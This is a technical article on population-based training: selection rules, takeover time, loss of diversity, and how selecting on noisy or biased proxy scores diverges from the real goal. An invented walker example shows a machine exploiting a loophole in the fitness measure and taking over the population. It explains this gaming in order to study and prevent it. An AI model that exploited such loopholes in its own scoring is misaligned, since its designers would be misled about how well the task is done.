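# Diversity Collapse and Premature Convergence in Population-Based Training on Proxy Scores

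## What population-based training is and how it settles on one strategy

Population-based training (PBT) is a machine-learning method that trains many learners, called *members* of the population, side by side. At intervals, the procedure compares members by a score, called their *fitness*, overwrites the weakest with copies of the strongest, and alters the copies a little before training resumes. Researchers at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, introduced the method under this name in 2017. Its main ideas come from genetic algorithms, an older family of search methods modelled on natural selection.

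Copying makes members more alike, so variants of one strategy can fill the population before the others have trained long enough to reveal their potential. The score is also usually a proxy for something harder to measure, so the strategy that fills the population may score well but do the task poorly.

### The loop of 2017

A neural network learns through small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Hyperparameters are settings that control how the network learns, and training does not adjust them. The best known is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Poor values can ruin a run, and the best values may change as training proceeds. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) starts from two common ways of choosing hyperparameters. Parallel search trains many networks at once under different settings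 and keeps the best. It takes no longer than a single run but uses much of the computing on settings that turn out badly. Sequential search uses the result of each run to choose the settings of the next. It generally finds better settings but takes many times as long. Population-based training (PBT) begins as a parallel search, then passes weights and settings between the runs while they are still under way.

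The algorithm cycles each member through five operations, which the paper calls step, eval, ready, exploit and explore. *Step* adjusts the member's weights under its current hyperparameters. *Eval* measures its fitness. *Ready* checks whether enough training has passed since the last change, which was between one and ten million steps of play for the game agents and 2,000 training steps for a translation model. *Exploit* compares the member with the rest. Under truncation selection, the variant that did best in the experiments, a member in the bottom 20% replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a member drawn at random from the top 20%. *Explore* then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8. In a population of 40, the eight lowest-scoring members copy from the eight highest, and a copied learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008. Training continues from the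 copied weights. The algorithm needs no central coordinator, because each member can read the others' scores and saved weights from shared storage at its own pace.

A toy problem in the paper shows the benefit of copying. Two learners try to maximise Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²) but can only follow the slope of a substitute, 1.2 − (h₁a² + h₂b²), where h₁ and h₂ are hyperparameters. Both start at a = b = 0.9, where Q = 1.2 − 1.62 = −0.42. One has h = (1, 0) and shrinks only a; the other has h = (0, 1) and shrinks only b. Left alone, each gets stuck at Q = 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker learner copies the stronger one's solution every four iterations and slightly perturbs its own hyperparameters, the pair reaches the maximum. Most of the gain came from copying, with a little from perturbation.

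Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search on real tasks, using the same number of learners. With 40 members, the best agent's average over 15 three-dimensional game levels was 93% of human performance with random search and 106% with PBT. The average rose from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on a set of StarCraft II exercises. On one maze level, copying weights and settings together worked better than copying either alone. Populations of 20 scored 96.1 when they copied both, 74.2 when they copied only weights, 81.5 when they copied and perturbed only settings, and 82.2 without any copying.

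### A genetic algorithm with learning between generations

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the better ones more often and changes the copies at random. In PBT, exploit is the selection step and explore is the mutation step. The 2017 loop leaves out crossover, the mixing of two parents, so every copy has one parent. It also adds a long stretch of ordinary training between rounds of selection. In a plain genetic algorithm every improvement has to come from random change, whereas in PBT most come from training, and the copies inherit what their parent learned. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this to "Lamarckian" evolutionary algorithms, in which weights are inherited and hyperparameters evolve. The name refers to Lamarck, whom biologists associate with the inheritance of acquired traits.

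Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) model population-based training mathematically in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*. Their model has a fast process, in which each network's weights move down the slope of its training loss, and a slow one, in which copies of fitter members replace other members and hyperparameters change at random. The chance that a member is copied grows exponentially with its fitness. They prove that if one hyperparameter setting is uniquely best and selection is strong enough, the population's average moves towards that setting at an exponential rate. This supports the mechanism but is weaker evidence about any particular run, because the proof assumes an infinitely large population, where chance cannot eliminate a promising variant. "Best" also means best by the fitness measure, even if that measure is a poor one.

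The method is now used on problems quite different from the Atari games. The closest is robotics. In *ADEPT*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 16 simulated controllers for a robot arm and hand in parallel and made the bottom 40% eligible for replacement at each check. *Isaac Lab* (2025) describes PBT as a built-in part of the robot-learning simulator of the same name. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran the loop with eight learners for post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text. In other systems, the members are computer programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual setup: a database holds programs and their scores, the system picks one or more as parents, a language model rewrites or combines them, and an automatic test scores the result before it joins the database. The best-known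 system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, whose algorithms now run in critical parts of Google's infrastructure, according to the company's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). All Google Cloud customers have been able to use it since July 2026. They supply a starting algorithm and their goals, and the system searches for improvements, as Beyer (2026) explains in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*.

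Program evolution is PBT only in a loose sense, because nothing is trained between rounds. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which applies an open-source AlphaEvolve-style system to a matrix problem, stresses that the whole search runs on a pretrained language model without further training on the problem. However, copying and scoring still work the same way and fail in the same ways.

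### Convergence, wanted and unwanted

Once a population has found a good solution, that solution should spread through it. This is called convergence, and a run that never converged would still be using most of its computation on inferior members at the end. The usual criterion in work on genetic algorithms comes from De Jong's 1975 dissertation, *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*. A gene, meaning one position in the encoded solution, has converged when 95% of the population have the same value for it. In a population of 32, that means at least 31 members.

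The 95% criterion suits solutions written in a small alphabet of symbols. Two neural networks almost never have exactly the same value for a given weight after some separate training, even if one began as a copy of the other, so for PBT the criterion has to apply to something else, such as ancestry or behaviour. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two populations from their 2017 runs, one of image generators and one of Atari agents. In each tree, all the final members descended from a single initial one, so by ancestry both populations had converged completely. The researchers attributed this partly to the copying rule. A member copies everything from one other member, so the number of surviving founders can fall but never rise. They also noticed that sizeable rival families had lasted a long time before one took over, which counts in the method's favour. With ten members or fewer,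 results varied more and were sometimes poor. They suggested that a greedy procedure gets stuck when the population is too small to stay diverse.

A population can settle on one strategy even without selection. De Jong found that the simplest genetic algorithms were easily disrupted by their own randomness, and part of the reason is genetic drift: in a finite population, some variants leave no copies through bad luck alone. Leung, Gao and Xu (1997), in *Degree of population diversity*, proved that diversity in genetic algorithms without mutation falls to zero with probability one. PBT does not exactly meet their assumption, because perturbed settings and continued training keep producing new differences among the copies. The same reasoning still applies to the founding families, since no later change can bring back a family that has died out.

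A population is in *diversity collapse* when nearly all its members descend from one member or behave like it. *Premature convergence* is diversity collapse on a strategy that is worse than others the search could still have reached. Anyone with the family tree or recordings of behaviour can check for diversity collapse. Identifying premature convergence also requires a comparison with strategies the run has discarded, which a single run cannot provide. Whether a population has settled on the best strategy or a mediocre one, its members are similar and its best score has stopped rising.

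Low diversity alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares a population of eight PBT learners with two other population methods on eleven tasks. The worst fifth of the PBT learners regularly copied weights from the best fifth, while every learner's hyperparameters stayed fixed. The PBT population was the least behaviourally diverse of the three on six tasks, but those six include all the tasks on which it retained more of its earlier skill after training on something new than any other reinforcement-learning method in the comparison.

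### When the score is a proxy

PBT can select on a different metric from the one its members are trained to optimize, which Jaderberg and colleagues counted among the method's main attractions. Their translation models learned by gradient descent, which normally cannot optimize BLEU, a score for the overlap between a machine translation and human reference translations. PBT could still select members by their BLEU scores, so the population as a whole improved on BLEU.

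BLEU is closer to what a translator wants than the training loss is, but it only counts matching words and phrases, so a clumsy sentence can score well. A *proxy score* is a fitness measure that stands in for the intended goal and can diverge from it. Almost every fitness measure in practical use is a proxy by this definition, so it matters how far the score diverges from the goal after many rounds of selection. In the translation experiment, the divergence looks modest. PBT raised BLEU by 0.52 points on the validation texts that guided selection (23.71 to 24.23) and by 0.35 points on separate test texts (22.30 to 22.65), so about two thirds of the gain carried over. For the image generators, the team selected on a quality score from one small image classifier and reported the score from another, because selecting on the reported score might have fitted the models to it. Both scores rose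 by similar amounts, from 6.39 to 6.80 and from 6.45 to 6.89.

A proxy score can fail in three ways. First, it can be noisy. In the 2017 experiments, a game agent's fitness was its average score over the last ten episodes, so ten lucky episodes could look like skill. Xu and colleagues report the same problem with language models, whose validation tests are often small to save computing. Second, the score can be compared too early, before a slow strategy has had time to show its benefit. Third, it can have a loophole, a way to score high without doing what the score was meant to measure. A member that uses a loophole is a *gamed solution*. More measurement fixes noise, and comparing members later fixes a short horizon, but neither reliably fixes a loophole, because a gamed solution may score just as well on the hundredth trial as on the first.

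The choice of score can prevent some of these faults. Lee and colleagues trained their robot controllers on a shaped reward, a sum of partial credits that guides learning, but ranked them by how often they completed the task. PBT was perturbing hyperparameters that changed the size of the shaped reward, so ranking by reward would have partly compared settings instead of skill. Success rate could also mislead, at least in principle, because each controller is scored at its own level of difficulty, and a worse controller in easier conditions could outrank a better one in harder conditions.

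### An invented example: thirty-two walkers

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. Thirty-two simulated machines, each with two legs and two metres tall, learn to move forward. The designer wants machines that walk well. Fitness is the distance by which a machine's head has moved forward after ten seconds. Early in training the population contains three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Members | Average distance now | Distance after full training |
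|---|---|---|---|
| Walks | 21 | 1.0 m | 12 m |
| Hops on one leg | 10 | 1.3 m | 6 m |
| Topples forward | 1 | 2.0 m | 2 m |

The toppling machine falls forward and lies still, which moves its head exactly two metres. The mean fitness is (21 × 1.0 + 10 × 1.3 + 2.0) / 32 = 1.125 m. Suppose that each walker's or hopper's score varies around its group's average from trial to trial, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The 32 scores in one round of trials then have a standard deviation of about 0.29 m.

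The proxy fails in all three ways here. Because of noise, a randomly chosen walker beats a randomly chosen hopper in about one trial in seven, although hopping currently scores better. The horizon is too short, since hopping leads now but walking would eventually go twice as far. The toppling machine exploits a loophole, and averaging over more trials would only secure its lead. It would lose that lead in a one-minute trial, because even a novice walker that stays upright would cover six metres, but the hoppers would still be ahead of the walkers.

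Under the 2017 truncation rule, the bottom fifth of the population copies from the top fifth. A fifth of 32 is 6.4, so the six lowest machines, nearly all walkers, copy from the six highest. The toppling machine is certain to be among the six highest, and each copy has a one in six chance of coming from it, which makes one new toppler on average. If nothing else changes, there are two topplers after the first round, about four after the second and about eight after the third, enough to fill the top six. A population full of topplers would be a case of both premature convergence and gaming, while one full of hoppers would be only premature, because hopping is a real if inferior way to travel. Training between rounds works against either outcome. If it lifts the walkers past two metres while enough of them remain, the topplers drop to the bottom of the ranking and the truncation rule overwrites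 them.

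## Choosing how hard to select

*Selection pressure*, a term from genetic algorithms, is how strongly copying favours high scores. At its weakest, every member has the same chance of being a parent, and at its strongest, the best member replaces all the others in a single round. The person setting up a run controls it by choosing a selection rule and one number inside that rule. Tournament selection is the easiest rule to analyse, and the measures researchers built around it also apply to the truncation rule of the 2017 loop.

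### Tournament selection, step by step

Tournament selection fills the N places in the next population one at a time, with one tournament for each place. Each tournament draws a few members at random and copies the one with the best score. The number drawn is the *tournament size*, s. Each draw is usually from the whole population, so the same member can turn up twice in one tournament and can win any number of tournaments.

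The chance that a given member wins depends only on its rank. Number the members from 1 (worst) to N (best) and assume no ties. The winner has rank k or lower exactly when all s draws have rank k or lower. One draw meets that condition with probability k/N, so all s meet it with probability (k/N)^s. Subtracting the chance that the winner has rank k − 1 or lower leaves the chance that it has rank k exactly:

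p(k) = (k^s − (k − 1)^s) / N^s

Motoki starts from this formula in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*. With 32 members and tournaments of two, the best member wins an average of 63 in every 1,024 tournaments, or about two of the 32 in a round. The member of rank 16 gets 0.97 copies on average, and the worst member gets 0.03. With tournaments of five, the best member averages 4.7 copies and the member of rank 16 only 0.28. As long as the best member is rare, its number of copies grows each round by a factor of nearly s, the tournament size.

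The formula uses only ranks, so doubling every score or adding a hundred to each changes nothing. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) links the stability of tournament selection to this property and describes tournaments as the standard choice in evolutionary computation. Tournaments also take little computation. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, point out that a tournament needs the scores of only a few members, so many machines can hold tournaments at once without first ranking the whole population. They also analyse a gentler version in which the better of two members wins only with some fixed probability. At a probability of 0.75, the best member can expect 1.5 copies instead of two.

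### Selection intensity

*Selection intensity* is the rise in the mean score from one round of selection, divided by the standard deviation of the scores before it:

I = (mean after − mean before) / standard deviation before

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so the same scale works for metres walked and points in a game. Cantú-Paz's *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* explains that if the scores follow a bell curve, the intensity of a tournament of size s is the expected highest value among s draws from a standard bell curve. This is 1/√π, or about 0.56, for two draws and 1.54 for ten. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* uses the same quantity in a model of how fast a genetic algorithm converges, and extends the model to noisy scores, which weaken selection pressure.

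The distances measured for the thirty-two walkers had a standard deviation of 0.29 m, so one round of two-member tournaments should raise the mean measured distance by about 0.16 m. This estimate is rough because the walkers form three distinct groups, so their distances do not follow a bell curve, and because some of the rise would be due to luck in that round's trials.

Selection intensity, I, also predicts how fast a population converges on simple problems. Cantú-Paz tested his calculations on OneMax, in which a solution is a string of zeros and ones and its score is the number of ones. According to an earlier result by Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen, a population converges in about (π/2)√L / I rounds for a string of length L. For 500 digits, that is 62 rounds with tournaments of two and 23 with tournaments of ten, so making tournaments five times larger makes convergence less than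 three times faster.

### Takeover time

*Takeover time* is the number of selection rounds in which copies of the best member fill the population when nothing mutates. Goldberg and Deb introduced the measure, and their derivation for tournaments is short. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best member. Such a member can win a tournament only if all s draws come from that share, so after one round the share is Q^s. It starts at 1 − 1/N. Raising it to the power s again and again until only one other member remains takes about

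(ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

rounds. For 32 members and tournaments of two, this is (3.47 + 1.24) / 0.69, or about 6.8. The expected number of copies runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 20, 28, 31, rounded to whole members. The best member doubles at first and slows down once its copies start meeting one another in tournaments.

Takeover time grows only with the logarithm of the population. With tournaments of two, a population of 1,024 takes about 13 rounds, less than twice as long as a population of 32. Goldberg and Deb note that takeover time describes copying from a fixed set of solutions, while a real search must also build the good solution. They suggest reading it as the time before mutation becomes a run's main means of exploring. In PBT, continued training also explores, but after a takeover it explores from a single starting point.

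### Loss of diversity

*Loss of diversity* is the share of members that leave no copy after one round of selection. Blickle and Thiele (1995) used it, along with selection intensity, to compare the common selection rules. Motoki later showed that their tournament estimates were too low, and his exact values are the ones to use.

| Tournament size | Selection intensity | Takeover time, 32 members | Loss of diversity (Motoki) | Blickle and Thiele's estimate |
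|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no takeover by merit | 0.368 | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6.8 | 0.432 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.3 | 0.504 | 0.385 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.9 | 0.606 | 0.535 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.0 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

The losses are for a very large population, but they are close to the exact values for small ones. With tournaments of two, the exact loss is 0.415 for ten members and 0.429 for fifty.

In the first row, a tournament of size 1 is a random draw with no preference for high scores, yet more than a third of the population disappears. Each draw misses a given member with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. This loss is genetic drift, because chance alone decides which members leave copies.

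Blickle and Thiele's estimate leaves that luck out. In tournaments of two, a member of the worse half of the population can win only if both draws come from that half. This happens a quarter of the time, so the worse half shrinks from 50% of the population to 25%, and the estimate counts this net shrinkage, 0.25, as the loss. That would be right if every member left exactly its expected number of copies, but copies come in whole numbers. A member in the middle of the ranking expects one copy and gets none about 37% of the time. Even the best of 32 members, with two expected copies, has a 13% chance of leaving none. Motoki adds up these chances over all ranks. The gap between the two sets of figures narrows for large tournaments, where most of the members that disappear had almost no chance of being selected.

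The designer can reduce the randomness of selection without changing the selection pressure by shuffling the population, pairing off neighbours, copying the winner of each pair, and then repeating all three steps once. Every member then enters exactly two tournaments, and the best member is guaranteed two copies. In a large population, the expected share of members left with no copies falls from 0.432 to one third. The expected number of copies for each rank stays the same, so the selection intensity does too.

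The measure counts members regardless of what they do. It treats losing one of 21 walkers the same as losing the only member with a new gait, even though only the second loss removes a gait from the search and the first has very little effect.

### Scores or ranks

Fitness-proportionate selection, the oldest selection rule in genetic algorithms, sets a member's chance of being the parent to its score divided by the sum of all scores. The selection pressure therefore depends on where the score scale has its zero.

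In the invented example, the toppling machine's expected number of copies depends on where the designer measures distance from, even though the machines behave identically in every case. The machines' average distances sum to 36 m, of which the toppling machine contributes 2.0 m, so over 32 draws its expected number of copies is 32 × 2.0 / 36, or 1.8. If the designer measures from a line 100 m further back, its score becomes 102 out of a sum of 3,236, and the expected number falls to 1.01, hardly more than for any other machine. If the line instead moves 0.9 m forward from its original position, the score is 1.1 out of 7.2 and the expected number rises to 4.9.

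The same fault appears within a single run. According to Cantú-Paz, the selection intensity of the proportionate rule is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. For the young walkers that is 0.29 / 1.125, or 0.26. For a later population with a mean of 12 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m, it is 0.017, and selection has almost stopped. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* list two problems with the rule: one outstanding member can take over early, and selection pressure fades late, when scores have become similar. Goldberg and Deb calculate that if scores are spread evenly between zero and one, takeover under the proportionate rule needs about N ln N − 1 rounds. For 32 members this is 110 rounds, compared with seven for tournaments of two.

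Ranking selection avoids this by sorting the members and giving each position a fixed expected number of copies. In the strongest linear version, the number falls evenly from two for the best member to none for the worst. Goldberg and Deb proved that this version and two-member tournaments have the same expected results. They credit ranking with an "even, controllable pressure". The pressure is even because, in the takeover formula, the best member's share in the next round depends only on its share in this one, not on the size of its lead or the distribution of the other scores.

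Linear ranking leaves little room for adjustment. Motoki found that its loss of diversity stays between 0.349 and 0.432 across all settings for populations of ten or more. Exponential ranking, which gives each position a fixed fraction of the selection chance of the position above it, covers a wider range, but the same setting can lose much more diversity in a larger population. With the fraction set at 0.9, the loss is 0.366 in a population of ten and 0.950 in a population of 1,000. A given tournament size selects about equally hard as the population grows, which is a good practical reason to prefer tournament selection.

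Selecting by rank also has drawbacks. A member with a large lead gets no more copies than one that barely wins. Selection pressure also persists when the scores differ only by chance, because some member always ranks first. Jaderberg and colleagues used one rule that guards against selecting on chance differences. A member compares itself with one other, drawn at random, and copies it only if a statistical test on their last ten episodes finds the other's average higher by more than chance would explain.

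### Two rules called truncation

In genetic algorithms, truncation selection normally means that only the top share T of the population reproduces, and random draws from this share fill the whole next population. Motoki gives the loss of diversity as (1 − T) + T × e^(−1/T), which is 0.568 if the top half reproduces and 0.801 if only the top fifth does. Selecting the top half loses more diversity than three-member tournaments, which lose 0.504, even though its selection intensity is slightly lower, at 0.80 compared with 0.85.

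PBT's truncation rule is much milder. It overwrites only the bottom share of members, so the loss of diversity is just that share. Its intensity comes from choosing both good parents and bad members to replace, two sources that Cantú-Paz separates for genetic algorithms of this kind. If scores follow a bell curve, the top fifth averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth 1.40 below it. Each overwritten member therefore gains 2.80 standard deviations on average, and the population's mean rises by a fifth of that, 0.56, which is almost exactly the intensity of two-member tournaments.

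Under this rule, copies of the best member double each round until they fill the top share, because each member of the top share is copied once per round on average. After that, they grow by a fixed number per round. If the bottom quarter of 32 members copies the top quarter and copies of the best member stay on top, their number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and then 32, filling the population in six rounds. The table gives the same calculation for other shares. Its intensities assume a large population with normally distributed scores.

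| Share overwritten | Members out of 32 | Selection intensity | Selections until takeover | Loss of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 3 | 0.35 | 12 | 0.09 |
| A fifth | 6 | 0.56 | 7 | 0.19 |
| A quarter | 8 | 0.64 | 6 | 0.25 |
| A half | 16 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.50 |

A larger share shortens the second stage but does not speed up the early doubling. To get faster early growth, a designer has to make the top share smaller than the bottom one. If the bottom 40% copied from the top 20%, each top member would be copied twice, and the best member's count would triple in the first round.

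These are expected numbers, and they leave out effects such as mutation, which can spoil copies faster than selection multiplies them, and training between selections, which can change the ranking.

### How long the walkers last

Takeover time measures how long the winner needs, which is longer than the losers have. In the invented example, suppose that scores stay at their group averages, with no noise and no training, and that the bottom quarter copies the top quarter:

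| Selections | Topplers | Hoppers | Walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 | 4 | 23 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 6 | 32 | 0 | 0 |

In the first selection, the top eight are the toppler and seven hoppers, and the bottom eight are all walkers. The walkers start as two thirds of the population and are the best strategy in the long run, but they are gone after three selections. By then only a quarter of the population are topplers, so someone watching for a takeover by the leader might not yet be worried. The hoppers have grown from 10 to 24 and seem likely to win, but the topplers replace them over the next three selections.

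Two-member tournaments give similar results. The expected number of walkers falls from 21 to 14, then 6, then 1 over three rounds, and the topplers take about seven rounds to fill the population. With ten-member tournaments, fewer than one walker survives the first round on average.

A slow starter needs enough time to climb off the bottom of the ranking, and overwriting a smaller share of the population at each selection gives it more. Under the 2017 rule, which overwrites one fifth, the walkers would last four selections. If the rule overwrote only three members at a time, they would last seven. Whether seven is enough depends on how much training fits between selections.

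### The comparison in the 2017 experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues compared two selection rules on image generators, using a population of 45 and multiplying copied learning rates by 2 or 0.5. One was their truncation rule. The other was a binary tournament adapted to a running population, in which each member picks another at random and copies it if the other's score is higher. Both rules clearly beat training without PBT, on the quality score that guided selection and on the separate one.

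| | No PBT | Binary tournament | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score that guided selection | 6.38 | 6.77 | 6.80 |
| Separate score, same final generator | 6.45 | 6.74 | 6.89 |
| Best separate score at any point | 6.48 | 6.81 | 7.02 |

Truncation was ahead on all three. Its lead was very small on the score that guided selection and larger on the separate score, where the reported margins of error were 0.04 and 0.05. Truncation also did better in early experiments on Atari games. The team recommended it as a robust choice but said that the effect of different rules needed further study.

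The experiment holds the strength of selection roughly constant and changes something else, so its result is not evidence about pressure. By the arithmetic above, both rules have an intensity of 0.56 and need about seven selections for a takeover among 32 members. They also leave nearly the same spread of scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the variance falls to 0.69 of its former value under truncation and to 0.68 under the tournament.

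The two methods do differ in how much diversity they lose. In this version of the binary tournament, a member disappears if it meets a better one and no other member copies it. In a large population, that happens to 37% of members per round, against 20% under truncation. The tournament also overwrites half the population each round, including many members of middling rank, while truncation overwrites only the worst fifth. Either difference could explain truncation's small lead, and the experiment does not separate their effects. It also doesn't show that a fifth is the right share to replace, because Jaderberg and colleagues report no comparison of different shares.

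### Arguments for strong and weak selection

Legg, Hutter and Kumar describe the usual dilemma in *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*. Too little selection pressure slows progress towards the optimum, while too much tends to leave the population stuck in a local optimum, a solution better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

The main argument for strong selection is that it saves computation. Every round spent training a member that will never win is wasted, and training uses most of the computation in PBT. On a problem like OneMax, where each correct digit raises the score and no early choice closes off a later one, the fastest selection the population can support is best. Goldberg and Deb describe a bolder strategy for harder problems, which is to select very hard, accept that useful variants will disappear, and rely on mutation to bring them back. They think this works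 when the missing pieces are small, because the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must reappear together.

PBT does not fit that condition well. Its mutation step changes a learning rate or a similar setting by a modest factor, which cannot turn a hopper back into a walker. Only further training could do that, and it would have to start from the hopper's weights. The argument may apply better to program evolution, where a language model can rewrite much of a program in one step.

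One argument for weak selection is that selection can spread poor traits along with good ones. Goldberg and Deb explain that this happens when a poor trait occurs in a member that is good for other reasons, and that such accidents are common in small populations. In PBT this is the normal case, since a copy takes all of its parent's weights and settings, good and bad. Goldberg and Deb also analyzed Genitor, a program that replaced the single worst member at each step. They calculated that in a population of N, this alone multiplies the number of copies of the best member by at least e, about 2.7, for every N replacements, even when parents are chosen at random. When parents are chosen by strong ranking, the factor is 7.4. They suspected that such growth caused premature convergence and that this was why Genitor's author had turned to large populations and to several separate ones. Cantú-Paz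 also treats selection pressure and population size as a single trade-off, because stronger selection needs a larger population to succeed.

A middle course is to select gently at first and harder as the run goes on. Goldberg and Deb consider this sensible because strong traits can spread under weak selection while the population still holds alternatives for the other traits, though they doubt that selection could in practice be slow enough to avoid every mistake. The simplest way to do this in PBT would be to overwrite a tenth of the population early on and a fifth or a quarter later. This is a reasonable default for anyone who suspects that good strategies start slowly, but it rests on theory, and the 2017 experiments did not test it.

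Weak selection doesn't fix a loophole in the proxy score. The toppling machine outranks every novice walker, so it beats them at any tournament size above one. Overwriting three members per round instead of eight only delays its takeover from the sixth selection to the twelfth. The extra rounds give the walkers more time to overtake it and give anyone watching the machines more time to notice what the winner is doing.

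## Allowing for a score that is only a proxy

Selection intensity measures the effect of a round of selection on the score. The designer cares about the effect on the goal, which also depends on how closely the score tracks the goal.

### Goal plus error

Write each member's score as P = G + E, where G is the member's value on the real goal and E is the error, meaning everything else that went into the score. Assume for now that G and E are independent and that both follow bell curves. High scorers then tend to be high in both, and their lead over the average splits between the two in proportion to their variances. The share of the lead that is real is

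Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E)) = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. It is 1 if the score tracks the goal exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity and show that it also holds approximately for small bounded errors of any shape.

A round of selection with intensity I raises the mean score by I × σ_P, where σ_P is the standard deviation of the scores, so it raises the mean of the goal by ρ² × I × σ_P. Under these assumptions ρ equals σ_G / σ_P, which gives

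gain in the goal = ρ × I × σ_G

The average score rises by I of its standard deviations, and the average goal rises by ρ × I of its own. This holds whenever the average goal at a given score is linear in the score, and does not require independence.

If the correlation between the score and the goal is 0.5, three quarters of the variance in the score is error. Tournaments of two then raise the score by 0.56 standard deviations and the goal by 0.28, while tournaments of ten raise the score by 1.54 and the goal by 0.77. The goal gains only half as much as the score, but it still gains more with larger tournaments. With errors like these, any positive correlation is enough for selection to improve the goal.

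Miller and Goldberg built their model of noisy tournaments by applying this arithmetic over repeated rounds, and they checked its predictions on OneMax. In their case E is measurement noise, drawn afresh each time a member is scored. Noise can slow progress more than the initial correlation suggests. For example, with strings of 500 digits, tournaments of two, and noise with three times the initial variance of the true scores, the correlation starts at 0.5. The equations then predict that the average string will take about 224 rounds to get down to one wrong digit, compared with about 59 without noise. Progress starts at half speed and then slows further, because the strings become more alike while the noise stays the same. When 95% of the digits are right, the correlation has fallen to 0.24.

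### Why the top score flatters its holder

Suppose scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation with the goal is again 0.5. The winner of a ten-member tournament then has an average score of 115. If the error is noise, scoring the winner again gives 104 on average, because only a quarter of its lead was real. The highest score in a run is therefore a poor estimate of what its best member can do, and a final report should use fresh scores. In PBT, a lucky score normally affects only one selection, because each member is scored again before the next. If a program database stores only the first score, a lucky program can keep being selected as a parent indefinitely.

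Averaging k scores per member divides the variance of the noise by k. Starting from a correlation of 0.5, this gives the following gains in the goal, in standard deviations:

| Scores averaged per member | Correlation with the goal | Tournaments of 2 | Tournaments of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| No noise | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.54 |

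Ten-member tournaments on a single noisy score outperform two-member tournaments on a perfect score (0.77 against 0.56) and need no extra trials. However, they lose 73% of the population in each round, compared with 43% for two-member tournaments. Re-scoring uses extra trials but does not change the loss of diversity.

The table treats all the error as noise, but often part of it is a bias that stays with the member. A judge who overrates long answers will overrate the same wordy member every time, and all its copies too. If noise makes up one third of the error variance and lasting bias the rest, even unlimited re-scoring raises the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.58, and the gain from two-member tournaments only from 0.28 to 0.33.

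A larger population can also make up for noise. Rattray and Shapiro, in *Noisy Fitness Evaluation in Genetic Algorithms and the Dynamics of Learning*, criticise Miller and Goldberg's model for in effect assuming an infinite population. They study Boltzmann selection, in which a member's chance of being copied grows exponentially with its score. In an infinite population, overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly, so noise has no effect. In a finite one, noise speeds up the loss of variation and reduces the gain. When selection is weak, multiplying the population by exp((βσ)²) makes up for these effects, where β is the strength of selection and σ the standard deviation of the noise. With βσ = 0.5, a population of 32 would have to grow to 41. Rattray and Shapiro use the rule to find the balance between more members and more examples per score that takes the least computation. They count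 only the computation spent on scoring, but in PBT each extra member also has to train, which shifts the balance towards re-scoring.

Some members' scores can be noisier than others', and hard selection then favours the erratic members. *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* (Goschin, Littman and Ackley, 2011) shows this with a dice game. A player rolls repeatedly and adds up the results, may stop at any point, and loses everything on rolling a four. Each member is defined by the total at which it stops. Goschin and colleagues let 100 members with targets of 10, 16 or 22 evolve for 1,000 rounds. Copying the top tenth consistently filled the population with the riskiest target, 22, while copying the top half filled it with the safest, 10. Copying in proportion to score, which they prove favours the highest average in an infinite population, mostly produced 16. Truncation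 favours whichever member does best in its own luckiest tenth or half of trials, depending on the share copied. A designer who wants a robot that rarely falls should therefore be wary of copying a very small top share, particularly when each score rests on few trials.

### When the goal stops rising

Goodhart's law, usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms. *Regressional* Goodhart is the case worked out above, where selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. They regard it as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest form, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest to beat, since the designer can correct for it by discounting each lead, as in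 the example where the winner's score drops from 115 to 104.

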